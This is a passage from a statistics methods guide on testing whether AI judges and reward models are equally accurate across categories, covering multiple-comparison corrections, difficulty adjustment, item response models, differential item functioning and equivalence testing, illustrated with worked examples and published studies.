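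Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a related model to real data. Nine language models rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. The statistical model included a term for every combination of language model and group targeted by the comments. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, while chance would produce only about 13 even at a threshold of 0.1. After adjustment for the language models' general strictness, all nine were more likely than human raters to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely to rate comments about gay people as hateful. The joint chi-square statistic was 2,723. This is probably too high, because ratings of the same comment are not independent, but that dependence is unlikely to explain all of it.

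The interaction term, β₃, detects only differences in leniency between categories. It can be zero even if a judge makes large errors on mathematics, as long as they are equally often too high and too low. Comparing absolute errors as well would reveal this problem. The model also assumes that the judge and the people share the same cutpoints. If the judge avoids extreme scores, this assumption fails, and β₃ may reflect the quality of a category's answers more than any leniency specific to that category.

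### Turning scores into pass or fail

A tester can avoid these models by choosing a pass mark, counting how often the judge and the people agree on whether an answer passes, and running the ordinary chi-square test. The result can depend heavily on the pass mark.

Suppose the items in the 800-item example are instead single answers that people score from 1 to 9, and the judge always gives one point more, so it is equally lenient in all four categories. If the pass mark is 7, the judge is wrong only about answers that people gave a 6. Suppose there are 24 of these among the factual questions, 32 in mathematics, 30 in safety and 46 in instruction following. The counts of right and wrong verdicts are then the same as in the original example, so the chi-square statistic is again 9.44 and the p-value is 0.024.

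With a pass mark of 5, the judge would be wrong about answers that people gave a 4. If every category has 33 such answers, the statistic is zero.

A pass mark can also hide a difference in accuracy between categories. Suppose the judge scores three points too high in one category and accurately in the others. If people gave every answer in that category either a 2 or a 9, the judge would give those answers a 5 or a 10, the maximum score. With a pass mark of 7, all its pass/fail verdicts would still be correct.

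If a developer will use the judge with a pass mark of 7, the test at 7 is the relevant one. The judge in the first example would make more wrong decisions on instruction following, even though it is equally lenient in every category. Such wrong decisions can be very common. With a pass mark of 600 in Sunkavalli's study, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed according to the human scores but failed according to one of the harshest judges, Amazon's Nova Lite.

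If there is no natural pass mark, it is better to keep the graded scores than to convert them to pass or fail. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on health research methods, gives an example in which splitting a measurement at its median loses as much power as discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the split moves away from the median. A tester who needs a pass mark should choose it in advance, for the same reason that they should choose the categories in advance.

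Adding even one grade between pass and fail preserves useful information. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, stretched a judge's underlying scores away from the pass mark in 14 different ways. None of these changes altered a pass/fail verdict, but all 14 were visible with three grades.

Merging a middle grade into pass or fail can also raise some judges' accuracy more than others'. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), merging raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 84% to 97%, and the judges that used the middle grade most gained the most. Merging could also raise a judge's accuracy more in categories where it uses the middle grade more often.

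### Checklists with many yes-or-no lines

Some judges produce a score by working through a checklist. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers for required elements. It made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts (4.7%), almost all in the answer's favor. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. On average, its scores were about half a point too high out of ten.

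As with other pass/fail verdicts, the tester should compare each of the two error rates across categories, because overall accuracy also depends on how many of the required elements the answers contain. This judge would be right on 98.9% of lines if answers contained 90% of the required elements, but on only 94.7% if they contained half.

The worst five of the 130 checklist lines had 25 of the 85 errors, whereas the worst five would have about 14 if errors fell on lines at random. Only 34 lines had any errors, compared with about 60 expected by chance. If a category's checklists include several of these error-prone lines, the judge's accuracy there will be low because of those few lines, not because the whole subject is difficult.

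Errors also clustered by question. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of them, so a test across categories should treat each question as a cluster. It should also count missing verdicts. The judge's output was unreadable for 30 of the original 210 answers, all from three questions, and counting these as errors would raise the error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%.

Internal consistency, which measures how well the lines of a checklist agree with one another, cannot replace checking the judge's errors. KR-20, a common measure of it, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Like a correlation, KR-20 depends on how much the answers vary in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only that variation moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

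## Which categories differ, and whether the judge or the items are the cause

A significant overall test suggests that a judge's accuracy differs between categories, but it doesn't show which categories differ or why. The judge may handle one subject badly, or the items in that category may be harder to judge or have more wrong labels.

### Finding the category responsible

The adjusted residual measures how far a category's number of correct verdicts is from the number expected under uniform accuracy, in standard errors. If category i has nᵢ of the n items and the judge's overall accuracy is p, then

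residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − p) × (1 − nᵢ/n))

In the 800-item example, the judge got 154 instruction-following items right, and the expected number was 167:

(154 − 167) / √(167 × 0.165 × 0.75) = −2.86

If accuracy were uniform, the residual would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so the p-value is about 0.004. This is the same test as comparing the judge's 77% on instruction following with its 85.7% on the other three categories combined. Because the tester looked at four categories, a simple correction multiplies each p-value by four.

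If the items share prompts and the design effect is 1.9, the tester also divides each residual by √1.9:

| Category | Residual | p-value | Corrected for four categories | Residual with design effect | p-value | Corrected for four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.98 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Safety | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1 |
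| Instruction following | −2.86 | 0.004 | 0.017 | −2.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

If the items are independent, there is good evidence that the judge is less accurate on instruction following. The evidence is weak, as it was in the overall test, if there are four items per prompt.

A weak category makes the others look strong because it lowers the accuracy they are compared with. The residual for factual questions is almost 2, but the comparison group includes instruction following. The judge is 88% accurate on factual questions and 84.5% accurate on mathematics and safety combined, and the p-value for that difference is 0.25. Instruction following accounts for nearly all the unevenness, since 8.18 of the overall statistic of 9.44 comes from the difference between it and the rest, and 1.26 comes from differences among the other three categories.

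Picking out the most extreme percentage by eye is less reliable. Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, found that researchers in 13 psychology articles almost never followed up a chi-square test on a table larger than 2×2 with another test. One article compared patients in three care programs and highlighted the program in which 60.6% had commercial insurance. That program had only 33 patients, and the adjusted residual was 1.9. Five less striking percentages in the same table had residuals beyond 2.

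A tester may also want to compare two categories after seeing the results. Sharpe describes a cautious method that replaces the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors with the square root of the overall test's threshold. For four categories, the new threshold is √7.81, or 2.80. The 11-point gap between factual questions and instruction following exceeds this threshold if the items are independent (2.93 standard errors) but not with the design effect (2.12).

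### Correcting for several comparisons

Each extra comparison adds to the risk of a false alarm. Three common corrections deal with this.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

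The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. It finds the highest-ranked p-value that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/k, then flags that category and every category with a smaller p-value. Suppose a tester examines ten categories and six of the p-values are as follows, with the other four larger:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
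|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0900 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Bonferroni flags one category, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. In the 800-item example with independent items, all three methods flag only instruction following.

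Holm's method suits a release decision in which a single false alarm would have serious consequences, for example because the developer would withdraw the judge from that category. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for weak categories, where the developer would only collect more items next and a few false leads do little harm. Both methods make real weaknesses harder to detect than uncorrected tests do. If missing a weak category would be worse than a false alarm, a developer shouldn't release the judge just because no category was flagged.

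The correction should cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the final write-up. Chandrahas's *evalci* library does this automatically when it compares models, using either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg. In its example with nine language models, three of the eight differences between adjacently ranked models were not significant after Holm's correction. Benjamini-Hochberg would have found all 36 pairs significantly different, because every uncorrected p-value was below 0.05.

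Those three gaps all have a corrected p-value of 0.065, although they range from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Under Holm's method, a larger original p-value never gets a smaller corrected one, so several comparisons can end up with the same value. These values are best read only as passing or failing the threshold. *evalci* compares models, but a tester could probably adapt it to compare one judge's categories by entering category names in place of model names and choosing the unpaired test.

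### Why the worst category looks worse than it is

The lowest measured accuracy among the categories is usually below that category's true accuracy because of chance. If a judge's true accuracy were 83.5% in each of 20 categories and the tester drew 100 items from each, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 77% on average. On new items from that same category, the judge would average 83.5%.

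Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each category's accuracy toward the overall figure:

shrunken accuracy = overall + B × (observed − overall)

B is the share of the variance between categories that sampling error does not explain. When k categories are the same size, a simple estimate is

B = 1 − (k − 1)/χ²

because the statistic would average k − 1 if accuracy were uniform. If the result is negative, the tester sets B to zero and gives every category the overall accuracy.

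In the 800-item example, B is 1 − 3/9.44 = 0.68. The estimate for instruction following rises from 77% to 79.1%, and the gap between the best and worst categories narrows from 11 points to 7.5. Adjusting for the design effect lowers the statistic to 4.97 and B to 0.40, so the estimate for instruction following becomes 80.9% and the gap about four points.

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it has the same drawbacks as partial pooling of graded scores, especially with only four categories. Testing the suspect category on new items is better when possible. The tester chose the category before seeing those items, so picking it for having the lowest accuracy doesn't bias the new estimate.

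### When one category has harder items

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 200 items in category A and 80% of 200 in category B. The chi-square statistic is 7.84 and the p-value is about 0.005. The items divide by difficulty like this:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 152 of 160 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Category B | 76 of 80 (95%) | 84 of 120 (70%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

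The judge is equally accurate in categories A and B on items of the same difficulty. Its overall accuracy is lower in B because 60% of B's items are hard, compared with 20% of A's.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, used earlier to compare categories within each generator, can also compare them within each level of difficulty. The method comes from medical research. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, discuss how a poorly chosen comparison group can create a misleading link between a disease and a supposed cause. For two categories, the statistic is

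CMH = (Σ (observed − expected))² / Σ variance

The sums run over the levels of difficulty. "Observed" is the number of correct verdicts in category A at that level, and "expected" is the number A would have if both categories had the same accuracy there. If a level has N items, of which nA and nB belong to the two categories and the judge gets R right and W wrong, the variance is

nA × nB × R × W / (N²(N − 1))

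Here the expected numbers, 152 and 28, match the observed ones, so the statistic is zero. There is no evidence that the judge is worse at B's subject.

Both causes can also contribute to the same gap. If the judge had instead been right on 72 of B's easy items (90%) and 78 of its hard ones (65%), its overall accuracy on B would be 75%. The plain chi-square statistic for the 15-point gap would be 15.6 (p < 0.0001), but the CMH statistic would be 1.72 (p = 0.19). Ten of the 15 points would come from the harder items, and the remaining five could easily be due to chance.

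The CMH test adds up signed differences, so it can miss a judge that does better in A on easy items and better in B on hard ones. Logistic regression can detect this, and it can use a continuous measure of difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β(category) + γ × difficulty

P is the probability of a correct verdict, and β is the difference between categories after allowing for difficulty. In the original case, β is 0.81 when the model leaves out difficulty and zero when difficulty is included. Adding an interaction between category and difficulty tests whether the gap between categories changes as the items get harder.

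Either method needs a good measure of difficulty. If the difficulty labels were wrong for a random 20% of items in the original case, the judge would appear about five points worse in B on items labeled easy and nine points worse on those labeled hard, even though it has no weakness specific to B. The CMH statistic would be about 3.7 (p ≈ 0.06).

### Measuring difficulty without the judge's own errors

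The judge's own mistakes cannot serve as the measure of difficulty. If they did, its accuracy would be 0% on hard items and 100% on easy ones in every category, so a test that adjusts for difficulty could never find a difference between categories. Using the judge's confidence instead has a milder form of the same problem. A judge that is weak at mathematics may also be unsure about mathematics, and the adjustment would then attribute its weakness to the items.

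People can rate the difficulty of the items, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts, but their ratings may not match what a language model finds hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 fairly small language models that scored 1,600 summaries on four criteria. It measured how far the scores fell from what a statistical model predicted, given the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion being scored. The correlation between people and language models on this "residual hardness" was only 0.145. Checking a summary's consistency was much more often hard for the models, and judging its coherence was more often hard for people.

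Cong and colleagues distinguish residual hardness from ordinary difficulty because residual hardness measures how unpredictable scores are, not how wrong they are. Still, the result suggests that adjusting for human ratings could leave much of what makes items difficult for an AI judge unexplained.

The tester can measure an item's difficulty more cheaply as the share of other judges that get it wrong. This shows whether the judge under test is unusually weak in a category compared with the others. It can't distinguish hard items from a weakness that all the judges share, and wrong reference labels also make items look hard.

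Comparing two judges is sometimes enough to show that item difficulty is not the only cause. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats PGRM on mathematics but trails it on Focus. Both judges saw the same items, so a single scale of difficulty cannot explain why the order reverses.

### Item response models

An item response model estimates the ability of each judge and the difficulty of each item together, from many judges' verdicts on the same items. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

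P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the judge's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A judge with an ability of 1.5 should be right on 82% of items with difficulty 0 and 62% of items with difficulty 1. If its accuracy is 62% in a category where every item has difficulty 1, the items explain the low figure. If its accuracy is 45%, the judge probably has a weakness in that category.

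Land and Bikel used a more detailed statistical model of this kind to look for specialization among 114 AI models. They held the item estimates fixed and re-estimated each model's ability on each part of each benchmark, with a prior that pulled it toward the model's overall ability. The pull was weak, so it mattered mainly where the data gave little information about ability. The six reward models tended to do better than their own average on RewardBench 2 and on RM-Bench's safety items, and worse on factual mathematics questions. Most of the shifts were modest, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of overall ability across models.

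The difficulty estimates can also come from people alone. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each survey question at values estimated from human ratings, so the language models' ratings could not affect either. They tested whether each of nine models was unusually strict or lenient on each of ten questions, and 30 of the 90 effects were statistically significant. The models were generally less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide, but more likely to rate it as hate speech overall. The largest disagreements suggested that the models interpreted the severe questions more literally than people did. A developer could try to fix that by rewording the questions.

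### Differential item functioning

Exam designers have long faced a similar problem. One group of students may score lower on a question because they know less about the subject, or because the question puts them at a disadvantage for another reason. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly, depending on their group. In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Holland and Thayer (1986) applied Mantel and Haenszel's method to detect DIF by comparing students from different groups who have similar total scores.

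For AI judges, the groups could be reward models and language models. If reward models are right on an item 60% of the time and language models of equal overall ability are right 90% of the time, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). Many such items in one category would suggest that the category requires something reward models lack. The method needs a fair number of judges in each group, so it cannot be used to diagnose a single judge.

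Whether an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) depends on how the tester measures ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared how 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models responded to harmful requests in HarmBench. Some items showed DIF when the researchers matched models on their overall tendency to refuse, but most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on their tendency to refuse the same type of request.

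The overall score may have combined several tendencies, so models with equal scores could still have differed in those tendencies. But matching models within one type of request would also hide a real difference between developers that affected all requests of that type. Stewart and colleagues could not rule out such a difference, and they note that DIF does not show why a difference occurs. Similarly, matching judges on accuracy in mathematics would hide a general weakness in mathematics.

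Translation does not guarantee equal difficulty either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested for DIF in language models' answers to translated questions. On average, 48% of items in the mathematics benchmark MGSM and 32% in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU showed DIF relative to English. A judge may therefore be less accurate in Swahili than in English because the Swahili items are harder, even if the two sets are translations of each other.

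### Whether the cause matters

Someone who uses a judge may care only that its accuracy is low. In the example with categories A and B, one in five verdicts in B is wrong, and the harm is the same whether the subject or the difficulty of the items causes the errors. A developer who adjusts for difficulty and then calls the judge "equally accurate" would mislead this user.

The developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem. If the judge struggles with hard items in every category, it would make more sense to train it on hard items from each, or to send hard items to a stronger judge, than to train it on more examples from B.

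The exam researchers Dorans and Holland (1992) make the same distinction in *DIF Detection and Description*, separating DIF from "impact", the overall difference between groups' results. The user's concern is closer to impact and the developer's is closer to DIF, so the tester should report the unadjusted accuracies as well as any adjusted comparison.

Difficulty still matters to the user if the test set is harder or easier than the user's own work. If only 20% of the user's items in B were hard, the judge would be right 90% of the time there, not 80%.

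### Changing the items and testing again

Adjusting for difficulty depends on how well the tester has measured difficulty. Changing one feature of each item and running the judge again avoids much of this problem, because the tester compares each item with an altered version of itself.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this approach to look for weaknesses in 26 reward models. They made ten kinds of change to items from RM-Bench. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the answers, for example by substituting synonyms, adding formatting or translating them into another language.

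For each item, they measured how much the model's confidence in the better answer fell. For example, if adding a web link to the prompt reduces the gap between the two answers' scores from 1.4 to 0.8, its confidence falls from 80% to 69%. The verdict is still correct, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

Zang and colleagues then ran a paired permutation test. If a change had no effect, each item's difference in confidence would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times. The p-value is (c + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of random trials and c is the number that gave a result at least as extreme as the observed result. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. A model fails if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit set in advance.

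To correct for testing ten changes, they used a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that sets looser thresholds for a group of changes in which more of the effects appear to be real. On the chat items, confidence fell significantly in 107 of the 260 combinations of model and change. Chance alone would produce about 13 such falls at the 0.05 level without correction. Translation significantly reduced confidence in 22 of the 26 models and synonyms did so in 20, but adding quotation marks and similar emphasis to the prompt did so in only two.

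The paper states that 21 models failed on both groups of changes, but its results table shows significant falls in both groups for 15 models and in at least one group for 22. Some falls may be reasonable, since a synonym or a translation can make a good answer worse.

Statistically significant falls were common on chat and safety items and rare on mathematics and code. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are less robust in subjective areas. This is plausible, but finding a significant fall in one category and a nonsignificant one in another doesn't show that the falls differ in size. A tester would need to compare the sizes directly. *Reward Auditor* also doesn't test whether accuracy is uniform, because a reward model can be wrong about an item both before and after the change.

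The weaknesses seemed to matter in training. Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one language model on ordinary data and another on data with similar changes. GPT-5 compared the two models' answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the model trained on altered data tended to do against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. With only ten reward models, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.56 to −0.97. Choosing reward models from the two extremes probably also made the correlation stronger than it would be across all 26.

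## Showing that accuracy is equal enough

A nonsignificant overall test does not show that a judge is equally accurate in every category. In the 800-item example, correcting for shared prompts raises the test's p-value to about 0.17, but the judge could still be about 1 to 21 points less accurate on instruction following than on factual questions (95% interval).

Even that interval is too narrow for a pair picked after seeing the results. With Sharpe's cautious threshold of 2.80 standard errors, it runs from −3.5 to 25.5 points. *Scheffe-Marascuilo Comparisons among Independent Binomial Samples* applies this method to percentages. According to that paper, no comparison can be significant unless the overall test is.

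Medical researchers have often treated a failure to find a difference as proof of equality. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cites a review of 88 trial reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of the reports, the claim followed a failed attempt to show that one treatment was better. Only 23% set a limit on the acceptable difference and tested against it.

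### Two one-sided tests

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test on a sample can show that a gap in accuracy is exactly zero. A tester can only show that the gap is smaller than an equivalence margin, the largest difference that people agree beforehand to ignore.

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, explained how to do this for two versions of a drug. The null hypothesis is now that the gap is at least as large as the margin, m, in one direction or the other. The tester calculates

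(gap + m) / SE and (m − gap) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the gap. If both exceed 1.645, the tester can reject a gap of m or more in either direction at the 0.05 level. The p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

Suppose the tester had planned to compare mathematics (84%) with safety (85%). The gap is one point, and its standard error, allowing for shared prompts, is 5.0 points. With a margin of ten points, the two test statistics are 2.2 and 1.8, so the p-value is 0.036 and the judge passes. With a margin of five points, the p-value is 0.21 and the judge does not pass.

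A shortcut is to check whether the 90% interval for the gap, here −7.2 to 9.2 points, lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warn that 5% tests don't correspond to every kind of 90% interval, but they do correspond to the usual one with equal tails. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires a 95% interval instead, which halves the allowed error at each end to 2.5%.

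Schuirmann argued against an older method, in which two accuracies pass as equal if a difference test is nonsignificant and had at least 80% power to detect a gap of m. Suppose the margin m is ten points and a judge's observed gap is five. With about 200 independent items per category, the standard error is 3.5 points and the accuracies pass as equal. With 2,550 items per category, the standard error is 1 point, so the five-point gap is significant and the accuracies fail, even though the evidence that the gap is below ten points is now very strong. The two one-sided tests more sensibly fail the judge on the small sample and pass it on the large one.

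### More than two categories

With four categories, the tester can require all six pairs to pass. Testing only neighboring pairs isn't enough, because accuracy could drop four points from the first category to the second and four more from the second to the third, leaving the first and third eight points apart. The six tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If any pair's true gap exceeds the margin, the tester can falsely claim that accuracy is equal enough only if that pair passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

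The largest gap usually determines whether the judge passes. In the 800-item example, the 11-point gap between factual questions and instruction following has a standard error of 5.2 points, so the judge would pass only with a margin of at least 19.5 points. Picking this pair after seeing the results is not a problem here, because every pair has to pass.

A simpler requirement is that the judge's accuracy in every category be no more than the margin below a stated floor. A non-inferiority test checks this, since it tests only whether accuracy is too low. With a floor of 85% and a margin of ten percentage points, the tester must reject, for each category, the hypothesis that the judge's accuracy is 75% or lower. Factual questions, mathematics and safety pass, with p-values of 0.001, 0.017 and 0.009. Instruction following, where the judge's measured accuracy is 77%, does not pass (p = 0.32).

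A developer may need both the floor and the all-pairs test. The floor protects people who rely on the judge in its worst category. Given enough items, it would pass a judge with 99% accuracy in three categories and 85% in the fourth, while the all-pairs test with a ten-point margin would fail that judge. The all-pairs test protects comparisons that mix categories, such as a ranking of models that answered different kinds of question, but it would pass a judge with 60% accuracy in every category.

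*AltRA-Test* draws the same distinction for replacing human annotators with a language model. A model that is better than the humans should pass a non-inferiority test but may correctly fail an equivalence test, because it differs from them. The paper also modifies an existing equivalence test to check only the lower limit, which allows a fair comparison with its own one-sided test.

A fixed floor also prevents gradual decline. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes how each new treatment can be slightly worse than the last and still pass, until the latest is much worse than the first. The same could happen if a developer compared each new judge only with the one it replaced.

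Random errors in the reference labels shrink the measured gaps between categories, so a judge can pass an all-pairs test even when a true gap is larger than the margin. EMA warns of a similar problem in clinical trials, where poor conduct makes treatments look more alike than they are. If the labels were coin flips, every judge would have 50% accuracy in every category and would pass the all-pairs test with enough items. But bad labels usually lower measured accuracy, so they make a floor test harder to pass.

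### How many items equivalence takes

If two categories have the same true accuracy, p, the number of independent items needed in each for 80% power is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% chance of failure equally between the two directions. With 85% accuracy, a five-point margin requires 874 items per category and a ten-point margin requires 219. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use this formula, and UC Davis Health's *Equivalence Test* gives the same figure of 219 for a drug with an 85% response rate.

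Other requirements raise the number:

| Requirement | Items per category, 5-point margin | Items per category, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, no true gap | 874 | 219 |
| Same, using a 95% interval | 1,072 | 268 |
| Same as the first row, with a design effect of 1.9 | 1,660 | 415 |
| Two categories, true gap of two points | 1,750 | 258 |
| Four categories, no true gaps, all pairs | 1,330 | 333 |

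A small true gap matters most when the margin is narrow. If the margin is five points and the true gap is two, the tester has to distinguish two points from five, which is harder than distinguishing zero from five. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* calls it optimistic to assume no true gap. The floor test, which checks each category's accuracy against a minimum, needs fewer items. If true accuracy is 85% in all four categories, about 165 items in each give an 80% chance that all four pass the test with a floor of 75%.

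Some published formulas give smaller sample sizes. Penn State's uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives 631 items for the five-point margin. Using 0.842 is appropriate when the true gap is fairly close to the margin on one side. When the true gap is zero, the test can fail in either direction, and 631 items give only 60% power. The tables in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) have the same problem.

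Singh's main point is still useful for comparing languages. When both sides of a comparison share their items, the number needed depends on how often the two outcomes differ, not on how hard the items are. The formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

where d is the share of prompts that the judge gets right in one language and wrong in the other. With 85% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 between languages, d is about 18%. A five-point margin then takes about 610 prompts, each in both languages, instead of 874 separate items per language.

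### Where the margin comes from

The margin should be set by experts in the subject, "not by the statistician!", as Schuirmann put it. The EMA said in an earlier guideline that no rule can cover every case. For pain measured on a 100-millimeter scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a margin of 9 millimeters, the improvement at which patients say they feel slightly better.

For a judge, the tester can work back from the decision it serves. Suppose a developer uses a judge to find out how often model X's answers beat model Y's. If the judge's accuracy is a, whichever model wrote the better answer, and X's true win rate is w, the measured win rate is

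aw + (1 − a)(1 − w)

When X truly wins 60% of the time, a judge with 85% accuracy gives X a win rate of 57%, and a judge with 75% accuracy gives it 55%. A developer who ignores two-point differences in win rate could therefore accept a ten-point margin in accuracy. If X truly wins 80% of the time, the two win rates are 71% and 65%, and the same developer would need a margin of about three points.

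When a judge filters answers instead, the margin depends on how many extra mistakes the developer can tolerate. If the judge checks 2,000 answers a month in each category and the developer can tolerate 100 extra mistakes a month in any one category, the margin is five percentage points. If the mistakes let dangerous answers through, 20 extra might be too many, and the margin would then be below one point.

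Researchers often choose margins with less regard to consequences. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used three points on a 100-point scale because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than typical disagreement between annotators. It also reported results for margins of five and seven. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) set the margin as a fraction of how much human agreement varied. This is realistic, but noisier human labels widen the margin, so a judge could pass more easily where the labels are worst. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked people whether pairs of answers were equally good and allowed a departure from equality of 0.30 on a five-point scale. The average ratings were all within 0.06 of equality, so a much stricter margin might have given the same result.

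One objection is that margins are arbitrary and can determine the conclusion. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, three of 15 comparisons between conditions were equivalent with a five-point margin, but all 15 were equivalent with a ten-point margin. One pair had a gap of 2.1 points and a 90% interval from −2.0 to 6.2, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reached either conclusion.

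This is a good reason to fix the margin in advance, but not to go back to a difference test. A difference test also has a margin, because any gap too small to be significant passes as "no difference", and that margin depends on the number of items, whatever the consequences of the gap. With 200 independent items in each of two categories and 85% accuracy, a gap below about seven points is nonsignificant. With 2,000 items per category, the limit is about two points.

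The tester can also report the smallest margin the judge would have passed, so that readers can compare it with their own. That margin is 19.5 points in the 800-item example. It is about seven points for Gemini 3 Flash on the three domains of Personalized RewardBench, if the pairs are independent. The overall test was nonsignificant for both judges (p = 0.18 for Gemini), but the evidence for uniform accuracy is much stronger for Gemini. Such reporting is rare in related work. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had declared a margin in advance.

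### The region of practical equivalence

Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the accuracy gap is small enough. The tester chooses a region of practical equivalence, such as −10 to +10 points, and a prior, which is a distribution that describes how plausible each gap was before the test. The tester then updates the prior with the test data to get a posterior distribution. The probability is the share of the posterior that lies inside the region. The framework of Dubois and colleagues for graded scores produces posteriors of this kind.

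With a flat prior, the accuracy gap between mathematics and safety has a 95% probability of being within ten points and a 67% probability of being within five. The 67% figure is more informative than a p-value of 0.21, from which the tester learns only that the judge did not pass. With several categories, the tester can calculate the probability that every gap is small enough. In the 800-item example, the probability that every gap is within ten points is at most 42%, because that is the probability for the gap between factual questions and instruction following alone.

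Bayesian and one-sided tests can disagree. Under a common Bayesian rule, two categories count as equivalent only if the 95% credible interval, which contains the gap with 95% probability, lies entirely inside the equivalence region. For mathematics and safety, the interval runs from −8.8 to 10.8 points, so the result is undecided, although the two one-sided tests passed. The results differ because the Bayesian rule uses a 95% interval, while the one-sided tests correspond to a 90% interval.

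The choice of prior can reverse the verdict again. If the tester assumes that gaps are typically around five points (a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of five points), the interval shrinks to between −6.4 and 7.4 and the judge passes. That prior may be reasonable if similar judges had small gaps, but using it means assuming part of what the test is meant to show. Also reporting the result with a flat prior lets readers see how much the prior affects it.

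A Bayes factor is the factor by which the data change the odds. If the probability of equivalence was 50% before the test and 95% after it, the odds rose from 1 to 19, so the Bayes factor is 19. The software package *baymedr* calculates Bayes factors for equivalence and non-inferiority designs.

Whether to use the judge also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argued that declaring equivalence is a decision, and that weighing its consequences can lead to very different results from significance tests. If wrongly treating the judge as equally accurate across categories is four times as bad as wrongly refusing to, the developer should accept it when the probability of equivalence exceeds 80%. If it is 50 times as bad, the probability must exceed 98%, so even the 95% for mathematics and safety is too low.

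### Four possible outcomes

A difference test and an equivalence test on the same data can both reject their null hypotheses, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes, or neither can, or only one. The interval for the gap shows what to conclude. These examples use a five-point margin and 95% intervals, and treat items as independent:

| Outcome | Example | Gap in points | 95% interval |
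|---|---|---|---|
| Different and important | QRM-Gemma-2-27B on Focus and precise instruction following | 58.2 | 50 to 66 |
| Different but trivial | An invented reward model with 85% and 84% accuracy on 250,000 items each | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Equivalent | Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle and society | 0.4 | −3.3 to 4.1 |
| Undecided | Gemini 3 Flash on arts and lifestyle | 3.5 | −0.6 to 7.6 |

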